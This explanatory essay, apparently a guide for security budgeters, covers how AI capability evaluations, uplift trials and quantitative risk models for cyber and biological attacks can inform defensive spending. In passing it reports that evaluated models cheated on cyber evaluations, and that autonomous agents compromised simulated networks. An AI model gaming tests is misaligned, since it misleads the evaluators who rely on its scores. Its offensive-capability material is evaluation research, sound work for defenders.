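# Using AI capability evaluations to decide where defenders should spend

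## What does an AI capability evaluation tell a defender?

An AI capability evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do. The evaluations that concern defenders measure skills an attacker could use, such as finding a flaw in software or getting a difficult laboratory procedure to work. AI companies run them before releasing a model, and academic groups and government bodies like the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also run them. Here, a defender is anyone who pays to prevent or limit attacks, such as a hospital protecting its computer network, a public health agency, a charitable foundation, or the AI company itself.

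A defender mostly wants to know the uplift, meaning how much AI improves an attacker's success, speed or reach compared with the best tools available without it. For example, a model that writes flawless scam emails gives no uplift to a criminal whose old emails worked just as well.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reported that two OpenAI models had compromised the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run, without human help. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed at every attempt. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organisations on computer security, responded the same day with a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). A hospital's head of security who reads both still has to decide whether they call for faster patching, better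 alarms, new backups, or nothing beyond what is already budgeted.

### The kinds of test

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) lists five kinds of cyber evaluation, some of which have counterparts in biology.

Question sets test knowledge, often by multiple choice. They are easy to repeat, and models do very well on them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. A model that answers such questions correctly may still be unable to do the work itself.

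In a capture-the-flag exercise, the AI system has to break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. These exercises vary enormously in difficulty. Bengio and colleagues mention a system that placed in the top 3% of a high-school-level competition in 2025 but solved nothing in a professional one. Models have since improved. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, Anthropic's model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks that no model could complete a year earlier.

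Simulated networks, which testers call cyber ranges, combine many such tasks in sequence. AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human 20 hours.

An uplift study is an experiment in which some people get the AI system, others do not, and everyone attempts the same task. In biology, researchers avoid the dangerous tasks for legal and safety reasons, so they often use harmless ones, such as growing low-risk bacteria.

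Forecasting studies collect predictions about how a model will affect the cost or frequency of attacks after it is released.

Only the uplift study compares results with and without AI by design. A capture-the-flag score of 73% does not measure how well an attacker with ordinary tools would have done. Testers can add a human baseline, as AISI does in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), which rates tasks by how long a human expert would take. In February, AISI estimated that the length of task models could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months. Two newer models then beat that trend, and did so well on the longest tasks that the test could barely measure their ability. A defender can use a trend like this to judge how much time there is to prepare, but not to choose which defenses to work on.

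### The attack chain

An attack is a sequence of stages, and the attacker has to get through them to cause harm. The best-known version for computer networks comes from the defence company Lockheed Martin and has seven stages:

1. Reconnaissance: the attacker studies the target, its staff and its systems.
2. Weaponization: the attacker prepares the malicious code or file.
3. Delivery: the code reaches the target, for instance in an email.
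4. Exploitation: the code uses some weakness to run.
5. Installation: the attacker plants something that will survive a restart or a password change.
6. Command and control: the attacker opens a channel for steering the compromised machines from outside.
7. Actions on objectives: the attacker steals, encrypts or destroys what they came for.

A bottleneck is a stage of an attack that holds attackers back because it takes a lot of resources or is unlikely to succeed. Help there can change how many attacks succeed, while help at a stage that was already easy changes very little. This is why it matters that, according to Bengio and colleagues, most cyber evaluations test isolated skills, not the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish.

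A biological attack also involves a chain of steps. An attacker generally has to acquire knowledge, equipment and controlled materials, carry out complex laboratory work, and then use the result to do harm. AI systems help most clearly with the knowledge, and they can supply some of the practical know-how that people usually learn in the laboratory. Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree about how much this help matters. Some think that equipment, materials and the difficulty of the procedures are still obstacles for novices.

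### Why a high score is not a shopping list

Rodriguez and colleagues give the example of a model that scores highly on a reverse-engineering exercise, in which it has to work out how a program functions without seeing its source code. A company cannot decide from that score whether to buy technology that makes its software harder to reverse-engineer, or whether to rewrite its incident response plan. In their view, it also needs to know which stages of which real attacks become cheaper for the attacker, and by how much.

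A second difficulty is that the test conditions differ from real ones. In April, AISI acknowledged that its ranges had no active defenders and that the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. Zero Energy, the network compromised in December, partly addresses this limitation because it had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. But AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, and a criminal using the public version would face them.

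Scores can err in either direction, so a defender can't correct for these gaps by marking every score down. Bengio and colleagues note that scores come out too high when a model has met the test questions in training, and too low when it gets stuck where a human partner could easily have helped, or when the testers fail to draw out all it can do. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, accordingly treat evaluations as partial evidence, to combine with red-teaming (authorised mock attacks), threat intelligence and expert judgement.

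The tests are still useful because a successful run proves that something can happen under known conditions and with a known amount of computing. But the advice that follows tends to be general. After its April result, AISI told organisations to install security updates, control access, configure systems securely and keep logs, all of which was good advice before the test. December's advice was a little more specific. The trade site KBY Technologies reported in *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) that the NCSC wanted IT teams to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours. Unlike regular patching, patching within hours means paying for on-call staff and a quick way to check that an update breaks nothing. A test result alone cannot show whether that money would be better spent on, say, backups.

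### Adoption and harm

*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) argues more broadly that capability scores cover only part of a risk assessment, which ordinarily means identifying a hazard and estimating how often it will occur and how much damage it will do. A score identifies the hazard and partly informs the estimate of frequency. Whether attackers adopt a tool also depends on whether it saves them money, lets them hit many victims at once, requires little skill and gets past existing defences. The damage depends on who adopts it, and on whether it makes new kinds of attack possible or lets people attack who could not before.

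Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing, the use of fake messages to trick people into giving up passwords or money. The FBI's complaint centre saw no notable increase in phishing in 2023, although ChatGPT had appeared in November 2022. A separate industry count fell suddenly after March 2023, and the group that keeps it attributed the drop to the closure of Freenom, a service that gave away internet domains. If losing free domains hurt phishers more than ChatGPT helped them, writing the emails was probably never their main constraint. The researchers also allow that criminals may just have been slow to adopt AI.

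Lukošiūtė and Swanda also tested three models from 2024 with 100 realistic technical questions. The models complied at least 90% of the time and answered correctly between a third and a little over half of the time. Despite these results, they judged the risk only moderate, because the models' help sped up known techniques for people who already had some skill.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge the objection that nobody can reliably predict which capabilities will become dangerous, so it is better to test broadly and treat the results as an early warning. They reply that money and attention are limited and somebody has to set priorities. Events in 2026 partly support both positions. In September, Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that no comparable rise in attacks had appeared.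 By 24 November, Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reported that the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency attributed the rise to the wide availability of hacking frameworks, cheap open models and illegally resold access to closed ones. Lukošiūtė and Swanda had named low cost and easy access as two of the conditions for adoption, so their framework explains the rise fairly well. Their "moderate" verdict, however, applies to 2024 models, and a defender who waited for evidence of adoption before spending anything would have received it about two months after the attacks began to rise.

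### Four links from a score to a choice

To get from a test result to a purchase, a defender has to make four inferences:

- From score to uplift. How much better does a real attacker do with this model than with the tools they already have?
- From uplift to expected loss, which is the harm of each outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over outcomes. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, build the estimate from the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage when it does.
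- From expected loss to the effect of a defence. How much of the loss would a given measure remove, once attackers have had time to adjust to it?
- From that effect to a choice between measures that compete for the same budget.

In a hypothetical example, a hospital faces 20 ransomware attempts a year, each with a 1% chance of success, and each success costs $5 million. Its expected loss is $1 million a year. A new model comes out, and the hospital's analysts conclude from the test results that the chance of success will double to 2%, raising the expected loss to $2 million. Faster patching would cost $300,000 a year and halve the chance of success. Better backups would cost $900,000 and cut the damage from each success to $2 million.

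Before the new model, patching saved $500,000, which was more than it cost, while backups saved $600,000, which was less than they cost. After it, patching saves $1 million, and adding backups saves another $600,000, which is still less than they cost. The risk has doubled, but the hospital should still buy only patching. If the chance of success had risen to 4%, adding backups to patching would have saved $1.2 million, and the hospital should have bought both. An evaluation score matters to a defender only if it changes the estimated risk enough to change what is worth buying, and how much change that takes differs for each defender.

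The link from uplift to loss is perhaps the easiest to underrate. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes how the WannaCry ransomware of 2017 turned a single leaked hacking capability into worldwide disruption. North Korea's aims, the way Britain's National Health Service had set up its computers and the maturing of Bitcoin all contributed, and testing the leaked tool would have revealed none of them. Gekker and colleagues want researchers to trace such paths from capability to harm systematically, so that both investment and further testing go to the capabilities most likely to do severe harm. Several of them work for Irregular, which sells AI evaluations, though this proposal would give evaluators reasons to drop some tests as well as add others.

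### Who decides, and what they can buy

| Defender | What it can pay for | What the money changes |
|---|---|---|
| Firms and public bodies that run networks | Patching, access controls, detection of intruders, incident response, backups | The chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage if it does |
| Companies that make DNA to order | Screening, which means checking orders for dangerous sequences and customers for a legitimate purpose | Access to materials |
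| Governments | Stockpiles of vaccines, medicines and protective equipment; security advice and standards; testing institutes | Mostly the damage, and what other defenders know |
| Funders | Repairs to widely shared software, defensive research, uplift studies | Gaps that no single firm has reason to fill |
| AI developers | Training models to refuse, filters on requests and answers, account bans, access for vetted users only, more testing | How much help attackers get from AI |

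Unusually, many AI developers have committed in advance to act on test results. A capability threshold is a level of measured capability that triggers an action agreed beforehand. Jackson and colleagues report that OpenAI's "High" level for cyber covers a model that can automate whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets. Developers also do threat modelling, which Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes as systematically anticipating how different attackers might use frontier AI (the most advanced models) to do harm. A score can therefore lead a developer fairly directly to add a safeguard. In 2025 several companies added protections against biological misuse because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices, which is a much lower bar than showing that they would.

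A hospital has no such rule to follow, and it can't rely on the developers' precautions either. The safeguards on a company's own service don't stop attackers who use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run offline, where the developer can't see what they do. Patching protects the hospital whichever model the attacker uses, but it doesn't protect other hospitals or clinics.

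## What have uplift studies found so far?

Two randomised trials published in 2026 measured uplift directly, one in hacking and one in laboratory biology. Both found little or no statistically significant gain on the complete task. That same year, AI agents working without people began breaking into simulated company networks that every earlier model had failed to breach. A security manager setting a budget could reach very different estimates of the risk depending on which kind of result they used.

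### The hacking trial

AISI commissioned the hacking trial from RAND, a non-profit research institute. Between September 2025 and January 2026, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues gave 157 participants hacking challenges that made up three complete attack chains (*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, 2026). Only half of the participants could use AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

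Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants. The uplift estimates for completing a chain were generally not statistically significant, so chance differences between the people with AI and those without could plausibly explain them. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these differences weren't significant either.

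AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, in which the models gave novices some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue, rather than a boost at every stage. So they advise companies to expect more persistent attackers and to keep patching known flaws.

Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer them, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured the models together with their safeguards. An attacker using an open-weight model with its safeguards removed might have got more help than these participants, or less, because the open models of the time were weaker.

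### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, help beginners with the laboratory work involved in building a virus from its genetic sequence. The research organisation Active Site ran the trial, using a harmless virus.

The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They worked alone, in 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. One group had the internet with AI tools blocked, while the other had the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers (filters that catch dangerous requests) switched off. The researchers set goals, such as keeping human cells alive through three rounds of regrowth, but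 gave no written procedure, so participants had to find a method and pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

The main measure was whether someone completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Dividing the first rate by the second gives 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. A confidence interval is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, so AI could have cut novices' success rate by about three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

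The secondary results suggest a modest benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and significant, although excluding people who stopped attending can bias the comparison.

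Hong and colleagues also pooled the five tasks in a statistical model, a step they added after the main analysis. They estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, but that count is weaker evidence than it seems because a person who gives up early on a task is missing from all its later steps.

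The chat logs suggest some reasons the models didn't help more. Participants got usable instructions for cell culture but struggled to assemble DNA, where the models often supplied wrong sequences and reagents. Beginners may not have known enough to catch the mistakes. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image, and heavier users did no better at cell culture than lighter users. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to see it as less helpful, while people without it grew more convinced that it would have helped them.

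The trial covered only part of a biological attack. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not need to obtain any materials. Some of the tasks were simplified, and participants did each one separately rather than as part of one project.

### What an insignificant result leaves open

Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size, if the effect is real. Hong and colleagues designed their trial for 90% power, assuming that 18.8% of people without AI and 40.4% of people with it would complete the core tasks. The tasks turned out to be much harder than expected, and there were only nine successes in total, too few to compare the two groups well. They calculated that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

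If the success rate starts at 6.6%, doubling the odds of success would raise it to about 12%, and tripling them would raise it to about 17%. So if AI had raised novices' success rate from 6.6% to 12%, the trial would probably have failed to detect the effect.

The data do make very large effects unlikely, which is all some defenders need to know. The hypothetical hospital in the previous section would buy the same defences if its risk doubled, but different ones if it quadrupled. An interval that stops at 2.62 would be useful to such a defender, at least for the models tested.

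Splitting participants by skill, as RAND did, leaves even fewer people in each comparison. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of RAND's participants were novices, about 39 with AI and 39 without, and that 20% finished the easiest chain without AI and 38% with it. The 95% confidence interval around that 18-point gain would run from about −2 to +38 points, so the data would be consistent with both no uplift and a near-tripling of the success rate.

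### AI agents working alone

Tests of autonomous agents need no participants, so testers can repeat them whenever a new model appears. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", the 32-step simulated attack. AISI reported that the model finished in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on a second network, "Cooling Tower", which includes the kind of computers that control industrial machinery.

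By May, AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which solved "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10. Both networks were small and undefended, and the models started with access to them.

Zero Energy, the hardened network in December's test, was a more difficult target. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the last one. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), citing AISI's technical report, says GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The models received only an objective and had to devise new techniques and build or repair their own tools to reach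 it.

Several conditions made the attacks easier. Zorz reports that the network had automated protection on its machines but no person or AI system responding to intrusions. AISI had turned off a group of Windows security features that worked badly in the simulation. A mistake in the router's setup also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The 12 runs were repeat attempts at one target. They make it very likely that GPT-6.2 Astra would beat this network at least 70% of the time, but another network might contain an obstacle it never gets past.

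The jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra looks smaller across a wider set of targets than on Zero Energy, where the success rate rose from 0% to 100%. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which included tests on real software and hardware, the success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category.

Autonomous scores also have measurement problems. In July, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which could make scores too high. Limits on computing can make them too low. For example, Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit AISI had set for its April network tests.

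### Why the trials and the autonomous tests differ

The most useful comparison comes from RAND's own researchers. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the challenges from the human trial to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. People using 2025 chatbots had been given eight hours and had mostly failed the harder challenges. The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful cyber knowledge, and they intervened only when a process hung.

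The challenges were the same, so their difficulty can't explain the gap. But the models were newer, and an agent now carried out the attack itself, whereas before a person had worked from a chatbot's advice. The retest can't separate the effects of these two changes, but defenders may not need that distinction, since attackers get both improvements together.

The retest doesn't provide a new uplift figure because RAND did not recruit another group of novices. Some people would still struggle to install Claude Code, although Sperisen and colleagues think this barrier is falling quickly. They also saw one model build on another model's progress against a target, which saved time and money. A company that only partly cleans up after an intrusion could make the next one faster and cheaper in the same way.

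The evidence on which attackers gain most is less clear. RAND's estimates were larger for novices, but in a hacking contest, experienced teams gained a lot from AI and less-skilled teams did worse. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes organiser Hack The Box's analysis of the contest's 1,078 teams, 120 of which used AI agents. Teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so those that used it may have differed in other ways. Still, RAND's 5-point estimate is little reassurance for a defender whose likely attackers are professionals.

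RAND's challenges also had no live defenders, so the absence of defenders does not explain why the trials and the autonomous tests differ. It does limit both kinds of result, and Sperisen and colleagues want evaluators to add defenders who can detect and counter an attack. Such tests cost more, and their results depend on how good the defenders are.

Biology is different because much of the work is physical. A software agent can't do that work without an automated laboratory, so a newer model can't overturn the Active Site result as simply as Claude Code overturned RAND's. It could still help with the desk work that the 2025 models failed at, such as choosing DNA sequences. Hong and colleagues note that newer biology tools make fewer errors of this kind, and they warn against treating their results as a worst case.

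Both trials also measured how many people succeed in a fixed time, not how many attacks each person can launch. This matters in cyber because running an agent again costs little. Martin said that none of the weaknesses were new in the attacks the NCSC described in November, but that AI had made the attackers faster, cheaper and more persistent. An attacker could become much more dangerous this way without getting better at any single RAND challenge.

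### Old models and yearly budgets

The results of RAND's trial came out on 28 May 2026, but the newest models in it dated from August 2025. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview seven weeks before the results came out. Active Site finished its laboratory sessions in August 2025 and published in February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6, which later solved RAND's challenges, was already out.

Some of this delay is hard to avoid. Researchers have to recruit people, teach them the safety rules, watch them work for weeks and then analyse the results. For the Active Site trial, outside experts also had to consider whether publication was safe.

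AI capabilities could change a lot in the nine months or so between RAND's newest models and its results. In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would roughly quadruple in nine months. AISI's estimate from the previous November was slower, a doubling every 8 months, which would slightly more than double the length over the same period. AISI cautions that neither trend is a forecast.

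A hospital that sets its security budget each December for the following calendar year would have had neither trial to go on in December 2025. In December 2026 it would have both, but the models they tested will be more than two years old by the time it spends the last of the money. The Zero Energy result is much more recent, but it came out on 1 December, when many such budgets are nearly final, and it doesn't measure uplift to human attackers.

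The hospital also has to allow for models that attackers will be able to download during the year. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, found that recent open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. If that gap holds, attackers could be running something close to GPT-6.2 Astra on their own computers by the middle of 2027, halfway through the hospital's budget year. Holding back some money until June would let the hospital respond to newer tests, but any project it postponed would start six months late.

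## How can a test result be turned into an estimate of harm?

If a future trial found that AI enabled an extra one in ten science graduates to make a virus in a laboratory, a public health agency would want to know how many more deaths to expect each year. To estimate that, it would need a risk model, a calculation that turns estimates of what attackers will do into an expected loss. Researchers published two detailed examples in 2025, one for biological attacks and one for cyberattacks. Both lack data on some of their most important inputs and use expert judgement instead.

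### A model of lone attackers

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, considers one narrow threat: an individual, or a group of at most five, who makes a known virus and starts an epidemic without direction from a state or a terrorist organisation. An epidemic here means more than 10,000 deaths. The work comes from GovAI, a non-profit that researches AI governance, and the model multiplies six numbers:

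1. Actors: the people who have the relevant education and could afford the equipment.
2. Laboratory success: the share of them who could make the virus in a working laboratory if nobody interfered.
3. Operational success: the share of those who would also get past the obstacles outside the laboratory, such as avoiding detection.
4. Radicalisation: the share who would spend at least a month trying in a given year.
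5. Escalation: the chance that a released virus causes an epidemic.
6. Damage: the number of deaths if it does.

The evidence for these numbers ranges from decent to very thin. Righetti estimates the number of actors from US data on degrees and wealth, and the damage from the history of natural pandemics. The estimate of laboratory success relies mainly on a survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions), whose answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

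Radicalisation is even harder to estimate, because no terrorist has ever started an epidemic. Righetti looks at past attempts to obtain biological weapons, and at other rare violence such as plots against US presidents. The first suggests about 0.01 attempts a year per million science graduates, and the second about 0.1. The model uses 0.03, with a range from 0.003 to 0.3. Public records may miss many attempts. They list about eight US incidents involving the poison ricin this century, but some experts told Righetti that the true rate of intended attacks was above ten a year.

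Escalation depends largely on private conversations with experts. Righetti withholds some of the reasoning for security, so most readers can't check it.

### Multiplying it out

The first four numbers differ by education, so each education group has its own column. Arrows show the values Righetti changes in the AI scenario, and the last row is the product of the four rows above it.

| | Biology PhDs with laboratory training | Other science graduates | Everyone else |
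|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Operational success | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Radicalisation, per million a year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Successful releases a year | 0.0060 → 0.0121 | 0.0016 → 0.0343 | 0.0005 → 0.0104 |

Without AI, the three groups together produce 0.0081 releases a year, or about one every 120 years. Multiplying by the 20% chance of escalation gives a 0.16% chance of an epidemic each year. In the AI scenario, the total is 0.0568 releases a year, or about one every 18 years, and the chance of an epidemic is 1.1%. Righetti's published figures are 0.15% and 1.05%.

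Righetti's summary tables label the operational row as the share of people who would still be caught or stopped, but the calculation uses it as the share who get through. This is clear from the detailed estimates, where a 65% rate turns 33,000 capable PhDs into 22,000. The text also mentions raising the rate to 50% for less expert attackers, where the tables use 26%. Using 50% for everyone without a PhD would put the AI scenario at 2.0% a year.

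The share of releases by people without a PhD also rises, from about a quarter without AI to nearly four-fifths in the AI scenario.

### How much comes from the trial

The AI scenario starts from two hypothetical test results. In the first test, science graduates get three months, a basic laboratory and $100,000 to make a virus about as complex as influenza. One group has AI models from 2023, and the other has the best current models with refusals switched off. The group with current models has a success rate 10 percentage points higher. In the second test, graduates use AI to plan an attack, and a panel of national security judges gives the plans an average score of 7 out of 9.

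The laboratory result raises only the graduates' laboratory success rate in the table, from 1% to 11%. If nothing else changed, the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.16% to 0.47%, about a third of the full increase. The rest comes from Righetti's judgements about indirect effects. If graduates are also twice as likely to try, because they have a better chance of succeeding, the figure reaches 0.82%. Doubling the PhDs' success rate takes it to 0.94%, and the changes for everyone else bring it to 1.1%.

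The planning result doesn't change any number in the estimate. Righetti assumes that AI would help with operations, but that the newly capable graduates would be less exceptional than the few people who can make a virus today, and that these two effects would roughly cancel out.

The full ten points may also not apply to every graduate who makes a serious attempt. Righetti estimates that only about a third of attackers who put in one month would still be working after three. Trial participants would be paid for success, so more of them would probably keep going. But useful AI might also lead real attackers to persist for longer.

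No trial has found a ten-point gain. The Active Site trial's results are consistent with a true change in novices' success rate of roughly −10 to +7 percentage points, so the models of mid-2025 probably didn't provide a gain that large even on somewhat easier tasks. By the same arithmetic, each extra percentage point of graduates who can make the virus adds about 0.03 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic, if nothing else changes.

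### Why the deaths don't match the product

Righetti estimates that an epidemic would kill about 2.5 million people. Multiplying this by the probabilities above gives around 4,000 deaths a year without AI and 28,000 with it. The published figures are half as large, at 2,000 and 14,000.

The difference comes from how Righetti combines uncertain inputs. His Monte Carlo simulation draws a value for each input from its plausible range, multiplies the values, and repeats this 100,000 times. The published figures are medians, so half of the simulated results are higher and half are lower. The range for damage runs from 100,000 to 10 million deaths and is very skewed. A standard skewed distribution with those limits has a median of 1 million and a mean of about 2.7 million, because a few enormous epidemics pull the mean up. So the 2.5 million looks like a mean, while the simulated results reflect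 a more typical epidemic. Dividing the published deaths by the published probabilities gives about 1.3 million in both scenarios.

The published estimate is an increase of 12,000 deaths a year. Righetti values each death at $8.75 million, a figure the US government uses to judge how much is worth spending to prevent one. That gives roughly $100 billion a year, not counting other economic damage.

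Righetti calls these expected deaths, but an expected loss is a mean, and here the mean is much larger than the median. If the simulated results follow the same kind of skewed distribution, the published ranges imply a mean about four times the median. The increase would then be closer to 50,000 deaths, valued at over $400 billion. An agency comparing the cost of a vaccine stockpile with the loss it prevents should use the mean, even though the mean depends heavily on rare disasters that nobody can estimate well.

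### How uncertain the result is

Righetti's 90% range for the yearly chance of an epidemic is 0.02% to 1.4% without AI and 0.15% to 13% with it. For deaths, the range is 146 to 35,000 without AI and 1,200 to 305,000 with it.

Both ranges depend on the same uncertain inputs, so their overlap doesn't mean that AI might make no difference. If radicalisation is ten times rarer than Righetti thinks, both probabilities fall tenfold and the AI scenario is still about seven times as risky. The ratio is therefore more reliable than either probability. But an agency can't set a budget from the ratio alone, since seven times a tiny loss may still be too small to justify an expensive programme.

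Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median probability rose from 0.1% (range 0.01% to 1%) to 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%), and their median deaths from 2,000 to 8,000. That is half of Righetti's increase. Some reviewers' ranges didn't overlap. The reviewers had read a draft containing Righetti's numbers, which may have biased their estimates towards those numbers.

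The larger survey is a partial check on those numbers, because its participants hadn't seen them. On the most similar questions, their median answer rose from about 0.3% to about 2%. Righetti suggests these figures are higher partly because they include laboratory accidents.

### From benchmark scores to cyber losses

Cyberattacks happen constantly, so there is more data on them, but they vary much more. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation SaferAI therefore built nine models, each combining a type of attacker, a target and a method. The attackers range from amateurs who send phishing emails to spies working for the most capable states. Ransomware and infrastructure attacks have two models each, one for small targets and one for large.

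Every model multiplies the four factors described earlier: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. Modest increases in several factors can therefore produce a large increase in total damage. In an invented example, 100 criminal groups each make 50 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed and each success causes $300,000 of damage, for a total of $30 million a year. If AI attracts 30% more groups, lets each group make 20% more attempts and raises the success rate to 3%, the total rises to about $70 million.

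Murray and colleagues further break down the chance of success using MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics. They multiply the success probabilities of the tactics a given attack needs, estimating each on the assumption that the previous tactic worked.

The first estimates describe attacks without useful AI. They come from crime statistics, company reports and past cases, and an expert checks each model. In the companion paper on method, Murray and colleagues describe a small test of this checking. They secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three.

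The next step uses AI test scores from two benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag exercises, each rated for difficulty by how long the fastest human team took. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. Murray and colleagues mostly use BountyBench for factors that involve breaking into working systems, and Cybench for those involving cryptography or creative use of tools.

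They then picked five tasks of increasing difficulty from each benchmark. For each task, they asked experts to imagine an AI system that can reliably solve it and everything easier, but usually fails at anything harder. The experts estimated what this factor would be if attackers had full access to that system. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. They then discussed their answers in a workshop and estimated again.

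Collecting estimates from experts takes a lot of work. The model of ransomware against small firms has ten factors, so each expert had to give 50 estimates per round. Murray and colleagues invited 43 experts and nine accepted, which was enough for that one model. For the other eight models, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds, and a human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

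Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation combines the estimates. Each run picks one expert at random and draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, so it never mixes different experts' ideas of how attackers will use AI.

### What the nine models show

The calculations used the best scores available in October 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of Cybench and an OpenAI coding agent solved 12.5% of BountyBench. At that level, the estimated risk was higher than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in phishing by amateurs. Murray and colleagues estimated that the risk would be considerably higher still with an AI system that could solve every task in both benchmarks.

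The two exceptions were state espionage and ransomware against large firms, where the estimated risk fell. This drop is strange, because skilled attackers can ignore a tool that doesn't help them. Murray and colleagues offer two explanations. The simulated experts' estimates allowed for AI tools sometimes misleading attackers or slowing them down. Their ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the original ones, which removed some of the very high values and so lowered the mean. The second effect comes from the method, so it is not evidence about attackers.

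AI helped most with the tactics of Execution (running malicious code), Impact (doing damage, such as encrypting files) and Initial Access (getting in). The detailed results also include moving between machines and gaining higher privileges. But the pattern wasn't consistent, and in some scenarios the estimated chance of getting in fell. None of the four main factors was the most important in every scenario.

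Only the ransomware model for small firms allows a comparison between human and simulated experts. Their estimates of probabilities were close, differing by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. For quantities, such as the number of attackers, the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70% lower. These errors multiply, so if all three quantities in the model were 70% too low, the total would be too low by a factor of about 37. In the actual comparison, the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. The other eight models may therefore understate the risk considerably.

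### Where the estimates are weakest

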